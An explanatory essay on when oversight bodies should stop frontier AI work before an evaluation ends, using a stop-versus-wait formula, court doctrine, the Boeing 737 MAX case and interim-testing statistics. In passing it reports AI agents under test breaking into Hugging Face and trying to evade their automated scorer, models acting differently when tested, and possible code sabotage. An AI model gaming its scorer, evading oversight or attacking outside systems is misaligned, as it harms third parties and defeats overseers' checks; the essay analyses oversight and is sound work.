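# When oversight bodies should intervene before a frontier AI evaluation is finished

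## Where an evaluation can be interrupted, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as evading their operators' restrictions. An evaluation is the whole process of testing a model in this way, and an evaluation run is one execution of a test. An evaluation can last months and ends with a final determination, which may be a finding that the model has crossed a danger threshold, a decision to release it, or a regulator's ruling.

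Warning signs can appear well before an evaluation is finished. An oversight body, meaning anyone whose task is to check a developer's safety decisions, then has to act on partial evidence or wait for the rest. An interim intervention is a change to testing, training or deployment that somebody orders or requests before the final determination. Developers also make such interventions themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework (a developer's published policy that ties measured capabilities to required safeguards). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, partly for that reason, the company kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model earns rewards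 for completing tasks. Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued, to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

Whoever decides early can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is intervening against a model or run that was safe enough, and a missed danger, which is failing to intervene against one that was dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described a similar dilemma for policymakers about regulation as a whole: premature rules for poorly understood risks can obstruct progress, and moving too slowly can mean tolerating a high level of risk. His partial remedy is to issue rough commitments early and keep revising them, which assumes that a mistake leaves time for revision.

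Irreversible harm, which a later correction cannot undo, leaves no such time. Examples include deaths, dangerous knowledge becoming public, and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a version of this idea, since one of its five criteria for tracking a capability closely is that its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that where nobody can reverse a decision, control is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision before its effects become permanent. When the effects become permanent depends on the stage the model has reached.

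### The stages of one model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Each review is a hold point, meaning that work may not continue until a named person or body releases it. Other developers also test more than once. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine state when or how often the company evaluates its models, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. A finer division than OpenAI's shows more clearly who is watching at each point and what can no longer be done after the next step.

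| Stage | Who sees the results | What nobody can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Theft of the weights |
| Tests on saved copies | The developer's testers, sometimes a few outsiders | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Internal deployment | Employees and the company's monitoring staff | Leaked data; some of the model's influence on later models |
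| Outside testing before release | Government institutes, private evaluators, the developer | The chance to delay the model before customers rely on it |
| Published safety report | The public | Dangerous details in print |
| Staged release | Selected customers, then everyone | What users have copied or done; any release of the weights |
| Monitoring after release | The developer, users, outside researchers | Harm that has already happened |

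A developer can monitor a model's conduct during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags for misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. The developer can reverse most mistakes at this stage by returning to an earlier version, losing only time and money. But it cannot retrieve stolen weights or undo what a model in training has done to somebody else's computers. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises voluntary practices that three US agencies recommended in October 2026. These include conducting a structured risk assessment before any training run or evaluation, and starting only when the leadership is satisfied.

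How early safeguards must be ready depends on the model's capability level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it.

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tests it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, describes the aim of such tests as determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The developer can still use the results to change the rest of the training, but the public will probably never use the version tested. Outsiders have sometimes tested checkpoints too. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima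 AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke a system into failing, worked for several months before GPT-4o's release with snapshots of the model from different points in its training.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for real work inside the company, often before public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, drawing on the company's own account, reports that OpenAI employees can give a model access to more of the internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The developer learns how the model behaves outside staged tests, which matters because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Outsiders learn little about this behaviour unless the company gives them access.

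Failures here can also be hard to trace. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful autonomous action as dangers that precede any public deployment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that researchers often work with variants that lack the public version's guardrails, and that a malicious insider could use such a variant in an attack. Models also help to build and monitor their successors. Anthropic already relies on model-written code, with Claude writing over 80% of its internal code by June 2026. Sabotage by a model is still conjecture, but a model that sabotaged research code, or just wrote it badly, could leave effects that last after the model is withdrawn.

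Outside testing comes next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its researchers remove many of the public version's restrictions, set the model difficult tasks and share the findings with the developer. Some evaluators object that a review at the end of development misses behaviour that arises during training or inside the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). A tester who has a serious finding before launch can ask for a delay, but after launch has to ask for the withdrawal of a product that people already use.

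Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a "system card", when they release a model. It sets out what the developer tested and concluded, and most readers first learn about the evaluation from it, after the company has already decided to release the model. The developer can revise the report later, but that cannot take back a published detail that has already helped an attacker. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities.

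Developers often release models in steps. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington policy group Third Way, recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. The developer can narrow or end access as long as the model runs only on machines it controls, but nobody can do so once anyone can download the weights. Even when access can be withdrawn, users keep what they have already made with the model.

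After release, monitoring continues and other people find problems the testers missed. In June 2026 another company discovered a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and alerted US officials. The government then issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, and later lifted the restrictions. Sexton calls a judgement that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". New evidence can open another evaluation even after a final determination has closed the first.

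### Who can report and who can order

An oversight body that can see an evaluation's results may not have the power to act on them. Some bodies can only report what they have found to the developer, a government or the public, perhaps with a request to stop. Others can order the developer to stop, and a developer that ignores the order breaks a rule, a contract or the law.

Both powers exist inside a company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group closest to the evidence therefore advises leaders who also answer for the company's commercial results.

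Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, examining whether models in training, evaluations and internal deployment try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things assessors may see, depending on the evaluation. The pilot thus lets outsiders into stages that mostly only employees could watch before.

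Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not, as Infobae reports, merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish its conclusions and explain what it could not assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. More access would still not give evaluators the power to stop anything, and in October Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company had that power.

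Government institutes also mostly report what they find. The UK's AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and it does not approve or ban them (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). Its researchers can halt their own runs, as they did about an hour into a 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos, but the developer decides what happens to the model afterwards. Even access for testing can be precarious. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers pending a US review. By October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

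The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Commerce Department. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Without publications, it has lost a way to put public pressure on developers, which is one of the few kinds of pressure available to a body that cannot issue orders.

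Governments can issue orders, as with the Fable 5 directive, and so can courts if a claimant brings a case and persuades them. California may try to do this in the suit it filed against OpenAI in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would divide powers between licensed private verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce. Verifiers who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton thinks this division would slow enforcement and open the decision to political influence.

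Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. They contrast embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who can go from a question to a warning to an order. This may understate what reporting can achieve. The company that found the weakness in Fable 5 had no authority over Anthropic, but its warning led to the model being taken offline because it reached officials who did. However, those officials had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the government did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions. A report can lead to a stop without a formal link between the people who find a problem and those with authority to act, but the outcome then depends a good deal on who happens to receive the report.

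### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI companies traditionally ran their safety checks before release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. That was usually early enough for a model that only answered questions. By 2026, new frontier models were arriving within months of one another, so by the time a slow evaluation ended, the model being tested could already have helped build the next one. Developers were also using models internally before any outside review was complete. Many models now operate as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and can act on other people's computers while a test is still running. In July, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026),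 from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself. By November, OpenAI was describing pauses in internal training and its decision to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra as part of how it paced its work.

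## The cost of waiting against the cost of a mistaken stop

An oversight body that sees a warning sign halfway through an evaluation does not yet know whether the model is dangerous. It can still compare what it should expect to lose by stopping the work now with what it should expect to lose by letting the work continue until the final determination. Four quantities are enough for a first comparison:

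- p, the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence so far
- h, the lasting harm per day if the model is dangerous and work continues
- s, the share of that harm that a stop prevents
- c, the daily cost of a false alarm, that is, of a needless stop

The cost c covers idle researchers and computers, customers who lose a service, and delayed benefits. The harm h covers only what remains after later repairs, because an oversight body can wait while the damage is repairable. Since h is an average, it can describe a rare disaster as well as steady damage. If a dangerous model has a one-in-a-hundred chance each day of causing harm worth 3,000 units, h is 30.

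### The threshold for stopping

Each day of waiting carries an expected loss of p × s × h, the harm that a stop would have prevented. Each day of stopping carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, because the stop is needless only if the model is safe. The calculation leaves out the work lost by stopping a dangerous model, on the assumption that someone would have to stop it sooner or later anyway. Stopping therefore pays when

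p × s × h > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + s × h).

With c set to 1, every other quantity is a multiple of the daily cost of a needless stop. The values of p, h, s and c here are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

| Situation | h | s | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and a stop prevents all of it | 30 | 1 | 3.2% |
| The developer can later repair nine tenths of the harm | 3 | 1 | 25% |
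| Rivals or copies halve the effect of the stop | 30 | 0.5 | 6.25% |

An oversight body would be uncomfortable with a threshold as low as 3.2%. If it stopped a long series of models that each had exactly that chance of being dangerous, it would raise about thirty false alarms for every danger it caught. By the formula, the harm it prevented would equal the harm its false alarms caused, but developers and the public would see a body that was nearly always wrong.

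The value of s depends on what happens elsewhere after the stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, points out that stopping an AI agent at one site may leave it running at another. Perez also reports that Anthropic objected to the June 2026 US directive against its model Fable 5, partly on the grounds that other public models had comparable capabilities. If Anthropic was right, every customer lost the service, while attackers lost little because they could switch to another model. In that case s was low and c was high, so only a high p would justify the stop.

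A stop can also cause harm. Perez explains that in a chemical plant, the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and an abrupt halt may let them escape. In the formula, s would then be negative and no value of p could justify an abrupt halt, though a controlled shutdown might still be worthwhile.

Some losses from a stop do not depend on how long it lasts. Suppose an early stop causes a one-time loss of 20 units, whatever the final determination, perhaps because the testers must abandon a long test and restart it. Let p be 10%, h 30 and s 1. Each day of waiting then adds 3 units of expected harm and avoids 0.9 units of expected needless delay, for a net loss of 2.1. If the final determination is 2 days away, waiting causes a net loss of 4.2 units, less than the 20 units from stopping early, so the body should wait. If it is 60 days away, waiting causes a net loss of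 126 units, so the body should stop the work immediately. The two losses are equal when the determination is about nine and a half days away.

The same point appears in the threshold itself. Spreading a one-off cost K over D days of waiting gives

p > (c + K/D) / (c + s × h).

With K at 20, the threshold is about 35% when the final determination is 2 days away and about 4% when it is 60 days away. The expected date of the result can therefore matter as much as the evidence about the model, and it is easy to misjudge. A body that always believes the result is two days away will keep concluding that it should wait, and can wait two months without ever having decided to wait that long. The time similar evaluations have taken is a better guide than the scheduled date.

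American lawyers know this inequality as the Leubsdorf–Posner formula. It applies to preliminary injunctions, which are orders that restrain one side before a trial has settled who is right. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that courts should minimise the expected irreparable loss from a mistaken early decision. Judge Richard Posner expressed the idea algebraically in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). In his version, a judge should grant the injunction if the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the irreparable harm to the plaintiff from a refusal, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the irreparable harm to the defendant from the order. The two formulas are the same if the plaintiff's harm is replaced by s × h, the harm that a stop prevents, and the defendant's harm by c, the cost of a needless stop.

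### Option value

A decision about a risky model can be postponed until better information is available, though debates often present only a choice between allowing the model and forbidding it. Two economics papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed why the option to wait matters. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how much people would later value it unspoilt. Because development is irreversible and a preserved area can still be developed later, preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Henry similarly found that investment decisions will favour the irreversible course too often if the decision-maker replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages.

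Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 units if the model is safe and a loss of 80 if it is dangerous, and the probability p that it is dangerous is 10%. Publishing today has an expected value of 9 − 8 = 1, slightly better than never publishing. Now suppose a reliable final determination is a month away and the delay would reduce the benefit by 1 unit. If the developer waits and publishes only if the model is found safe, the expected value is 90% of 9, or 8.1. The ability to decide later is therefore worth 7.1 units in this example, which is left out if we compare only publishing now with never publishing.

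In this example option value favours restraint, because publishing cannot be undone. But a stop can also have lasting effects, so option value does not always favour restraint. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A court blocked it and the government issued another. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI developer under a long stop might similarly lose a research team or see its customers move to a company with weaker safeguards. If a few more days of work would do little harm and a stop would do permanent damage, continuing keeps more choices open, because the oversight body can still order a stop later.

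Weighing option value therefore means comparing which later choices each course of action would remove, and this does not always favor caution. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold back only its largest training run fits this reasoning, since it postponed the step with the largest possible consequences while smaller jobs continued to produce evidence. However, the smaller jobs carried some risk of their own.

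Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to the regulatory dilemma Karnofsky described. They recommend that governments start building the capacity to act before deciding whether to use it, through reporting requirements, powers to gather information, whistleblower protection and government testing of models before deployment. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and companies very little. An agency that already has the information and staff must still decide whether to stop a particular model, but it can reach its final determination sooner, which reduces the loss from waiting, and can target a stop more narrowly, which reduces the loss from a false alarm.

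### When the numbers are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p or h. Evaluators may disagree by a factor of ten about how likely a model is to be dangerous, and by much more about how much harm it could do. Estimating p from half-finished tests is also difficult. Records of past accidents help only a little. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and retained 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody had stopped the system. But to estimate its false alarms, an oversight body would need to know how often a warning sign is not followed by harm, and a collection of harmful incidents is a poor guide to that.

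The developer usually knows more than anyone else about the model and about what a pause would cost, but it also benefits if the oversight body believes that p is low and c is high. A formula can make a convenient guess look like a measurement. A dissenting judge raised this complaint in the case where Posner introduced his version, objecting to the use of mathematical terms for a judgement that courts had always treated as flexible.

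Still, an oversight body can often use the formula without exact figures, because it only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose that evaluators' estimates range from 10% to 20% for p, from 0.5 to 1 for s, and from 30 to 100 for h. The highest threshold these estimates give is 6.25%. Every estimate of p is above that, so the evaluators should agree to stop even if they disagree about all three quantities.

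Now suppose that s is 1 but h could be anywhere from 3 to 30, because nobody is sure how much of the harm the developer could repair. The threshold then runs from 3.2% to 25%, and the estimates of p, 10–20%, fall inside that range, so the formula doesn't settle whether to intervene. Narrowing p to 12–15% wouldn't change that, but finding out how much of the harm is repairable could. The testers should look into that before they run more tests of the model's abilities.

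It also helps to work backwards. If p is 10%, stopping is the better choice once the preventable lasting harm exceeds nine times the daily cost of a needless stop. Arguing about whether the harm exceeds that threshold is much easier than agreeing on a figure for it. Similarly, anyone who accepts that h is 30 and s is 1 but wants to wait must believe that p is below 3.2%, and others can ask why.

The formula is least helpful when h might be enormous. If h is 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and almost any suspicion becomes a reason to stop. Someone can always imagine a catastrophe, so a body that reasoned this way would stop nearly every model. The body can partly guard against this by considering the effects of its policy as well as those of the single order. If it stops everything, developers will move their work or learn to evade its orders, so c rises and s falls. It can also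 require whoever proposes a very large h to explain how the model would cause the harm and what would have to go wrong along the way. Neither step removes the difficulty. Where a severe catastrophe is a real possibility, a reasonable body may accept many false alarms, and people who disagree about the catastrophe will disagree about nearly every one of them.

### Why courts usually make appeals wait

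The final judgment rule of the US federal courts provides good arguments for waiting for the complete result. A party who believes the judge has made a mistake during a case must normally wait until the case is over and then raise every complaint in a single appeal. The federal statute gives appeal courts jurisdiction over "final decisions", and judges read the phrase strictly.

Courts usually wait until a case is over to hear appeals, for several reasons. Many mistaken rulings don't matter in the end, because the party they hurt wins anyway or settles. Appeal judges understand a disputed ruling better when they see the whole record than when they see a fragment of it after a hurried hearing. And a wealthy litigant who could appeal every ruling along the way could wear down a poorer opponent by delay alone.

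Each of these reasons has a counterpart in AI testing. An alarming early result may come from a broken test, or the developer may fix the problem before the evaluation ends. Evaluators with all the results can tell an isolated failure from a pattern. If any partial finding could halt the work, a competitor or a determined critic could hold up a model indefinitely by producing a series of them.

Courts accept the risk of a wasted trial to get these benefits. In *Lauro Lines v. Chasser* (1989), passengers from the hijacked cruise ship Achille Lauro had sued its owner in New York, although their tickets said that any lawsuit must take place in Naples. The Supreme Court refused to let the owner appeal immediately on that point. The company might have to go through an entire trial in the wrong country, but an appeal court could still cancel the result afterwards, and the Court did not think the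 wasted expense was enough to justify an earlier appeal.

The rule that appeals must wait for a final judgment has an exception for harm that a later appeal could not repair. In *Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan Corp.* (1949), a company claimed that the shareholder suing it had to provide security for its legal costs before the case went ahead. Winning that point after the trial would have been worthless, because the security was meant to protect the company during the trial. The Supreme Court allowed an immediate appeal, and the principle became known as the collateral order doctrine. As the Court stated it in *Richardson-Merrell v. Koller* (1985), the ruling must conclusively decide the disputed question, the question must be important and completely separate from the merits of the case, and an appeal after final judgment must come too late to be effective. A defendant who claims that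 a second trial for the same offence would be unconstitutional can meet these conditions, because a later acquittal cannot restore the right not to stand trial again. The plaintiff in *Koller*, whose chosen lawyers had been disqualified, could not meet them and had to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

The last of these conditions concerns the same thing as h. Courts in effect treat lasting harm as small unless a party can show that a later correction would be useless, and they do not first estimate how likely the judge was to be wrong. They also apply the exception to whole categories of rulings rather than weighing each case, which makes the outcome predictable and discourages weak appeals. An oversight body could do the same. It would wait for the final determination if a model gave bad advice in a closed test, but it would have grounds to act at once if there were signs that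 somebody was stealing the model's weights or that the model was attacking computers outside the test.

The comparison with lawsuits has limits that weaken the case for waiting. In a lawsuit, delay mostly harms the parties themselves, a court can often compensate them, and a judge is in charge throughout. A model that a company is using internally may harm people who have no part in the evaluation and do not know that it is taking place. U.S. federal law also treats injunctions, such as orders to stop, differently from other rulings, and these are the rulings that most resemble an interim intervention. A separate statute lets a party appeal immediately when a judge grants or refuses an injunction, because such an order takes effect at once.

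### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX provides a real decision on which to test the formula, using figures that a regulator produced at the time. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after taking off in Indonesia. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), all 189 people on board died. A faulty sensor gave a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

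Eight days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the existing procedure for this kind of fault, but left the aircraft in service. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020) records that Canada adopted the directive and was the only country to add new procedures and extra crew training. The official investigation was far from finished. According to a briefing paper for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report in November contained no analysis, and they had not yet recovered the cockpit voice recorder when they compiled it.

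On 3 December the FAA completed an internal risk estimate. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA found that even with the directive in force, leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. The committee puts that life at 30 years and the eventual fleet at 4,800 aircraft, while Good Morning America puts the period at about 45 years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

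The December decision concerned only the seven months until the repair in July, while the fleet was still small, so the case for grounding was weaker than the figure of fifteen crashes suggests. The committee's figures amount to one crash every two years for 4,800 aircraft, and by March 2019 there were only 387. If risk grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, the chance of another fatal crash before the repair was about 2%. At nearly 200 deaths per crash, the expected loss was four or five lives. Preventing it meant grounding several hundred airliners for more than half a year, and people would have disagreed about whether that was justified.

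However, the 2% depended on the assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired, which there was already reason to doubt. At a House Transportation Committee hearing published as *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that the system had misfired on two known flights before the estimate. One crew had recovered and the other had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate, but a crash in the first two would be surprising if the true rate were 1%. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give more than one expected crash before July, and over 200 deaths.

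Boeing had further evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

By December, p was largely settled. The FAA had already concluded that MCAS needed a redesign, as its head, Stephen Dickson, later confirmed in writing to the committee. The remaining uncertainty was about h, the harm to expect during the repair, and how far the directive to pilots had reduced it. Plausible estimates ranged from about five deaths to more than 200, mainly because of an assumption, which the FAA could have tested with ordinary crews in a simulator. In the first weeks of waiting, that test would have been more useful than anything the investigation in Indonesia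 was likely to produce.

The expected wait also grew longer. At a meeting on 27 November, a Boeing official told an American pilots' union that the repair might take about six weeks. The FAA's working estimate ran to July, more than seven months after that meeting. Over the same winter the fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft, so each month of waiting exposed more passengers than the one before.

At the House Transportation Committee hearing, Dickson, who had not been at the FAA in 2018, defended the decision by saying that the agency did not yet know the root cause of the crash, and that the flight data had also pointed to problems with the crew's performance and the aircraft's maintenance. The committee's report rejects this defence and accuses the FAA of gambling with public safety. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final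 Committee Report* (2020) states that the committee's majority staff wrote the report, and they did so knowing about the second crash. But the criticism is fair on this point. A regulator does not need to know the full cause of an accident to judge that another is likely, and the FAA had made such a judgement. The estimate had gone to a review board in Seattle, and the agency's head of safety told the committee's staff that he did not know its details.

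On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, and the European regulator and several others did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head said that its review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the agency that the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft matched. Boeing also reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS operates only when they are. The FAA grounded the fleet at three o'clock that afternoon. Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. It still acted before anyone had determined the cause.

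The three days of hesitation are easier to defend than the months before them. Two crashes in a little over four months suggest a chance of roughly 1.5% a day of another one, or about 4.5% over three days. That is not a small risk, but the evidence that would settle the matter was already on its way. This resembles the worked example in which the final determination is two days off and a stop is disruptive. But the FAA gave a different reason. It said it had no data to justify a grounding, even though the second crash was itself data. The December estimate implied a chance below 2% of another MCAS crash by early March. Either something very unlikely had happened, the second crash had a different cause, or the estimate was badly wrong. A regulator that took its own figures seriously would have given the last possibility considerable weight on 10 March.

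The FAA had called the grounding temporary, and lifted it in November 2020 after twenty months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), work during the grounding identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the two accidents.

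## What unfinished test results can show

An evaluation that is still running may offer only a few attempts from which to judge a model, much as the FAA had only two flights from which to judge how crews would respond to MCAS. A confirmed success in those attempts is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a protected computer once, and the testers confirm it, then the model can do it, even if it fails later. If it fails, the testers have learned something about how often it succeeds under those conditions, but not that it never will. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about audits in general, that finding one weakness proves a system is not robust, whereas passing a targeted set of tests does not prove that it is.

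### What ten attempts can rule out

A run of failures does put a limit on how capable the model is likely to be. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability r on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest r that still gives such a run a 5% chance is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. After 100 failures and no successes, it is about 3%. Drug researchers approximate this bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because nobody in a trial was harmed.

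Even a 3% chance of success may be too high, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who makes 100 attempts with a 3% chance each time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures, and in a demanding test a single attempt can be long and expensive.

Successes are much more informative. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The first success proved that the model could complete the attack, and AISI could have said so then. Even after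 all ten attempts, the true success rate is very uncertain, at anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones remained unknown.

A success also needs checking before anyone relies on it. The model may have seen the answer in its training data or exploited a fault in the scoring program. Perez notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had set out to evade their automated scorer. Reading the record of the attempt and repeating it on a fresh task can usually show whether the success is real faster than finishing the whole evaluation.

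Mythos also failed a test in April called "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness against such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April failure was not proof of a lasting inability.

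### Looking at the results as they arrive

A single success cannot establish a finding about rates, such as that a new model complies with dangerous requests more often than the old one. Testers usually check such a finding with a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference.

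That 5% risk of a false alarm holds only for a single look at the data, at the end. Checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as a result crosses the line raises the risk. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that five equally spaced looks at the 5% level raise it to 14%, ten to 19%, and a thousand to 53%. The risk approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, but more slowly than it would across separate experiments, because every look includes the data from earlier looks.

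Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before they finished, although most had no rule for when to stop. Some AI testers now work similarly. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing how models read financial charts, says that testers routinely end runs early because the budget has run out, the provider has withdrawn the model or the interim results seem clear enough.

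Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply the same stricter significance level at each. For five looks the level is 1.58%, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. In his calculations, a five-look trial needs about a fifth more patients than a one-look trial if it runs to the end. If the treatments differ by the amount the trial was designed to detect, it needs about 30% fewer on average.

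Pocock illustrated the rule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the third of five looks at the data, tumours had shrunk in 45% of patients on one treatment and 47% on the other. By the end, the shares were 34% and 53%. The final difference would have been significant in a single test, but it missed the rule's stricter threshold, and he judged it interesting but inconclusive.

The boundaries that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 require overwhelming evidence at early looks and less at later ones. The comparison below shows the two approaches for four looks, using O'Brien–Fleming levels from BCcampus' *Truncated studies*.

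| Look | Pocock: stop if the result is significant at | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if the result is significant at |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.82% | 0.01% |
| Second | 1.82% | 0.4% |
| Third | 1.82% | 1.9% |
| Final | 1.82% | 4.3% |

O'Brien–Fleming boundaries suit a test in which stopping early would have serious drawbacks and waiting does little harm. Pocock boundaries give a better chance of catching a real danger early, but they require stronger evidence at the final analysis. They would often be a good choice for a model that may already be doing damage.

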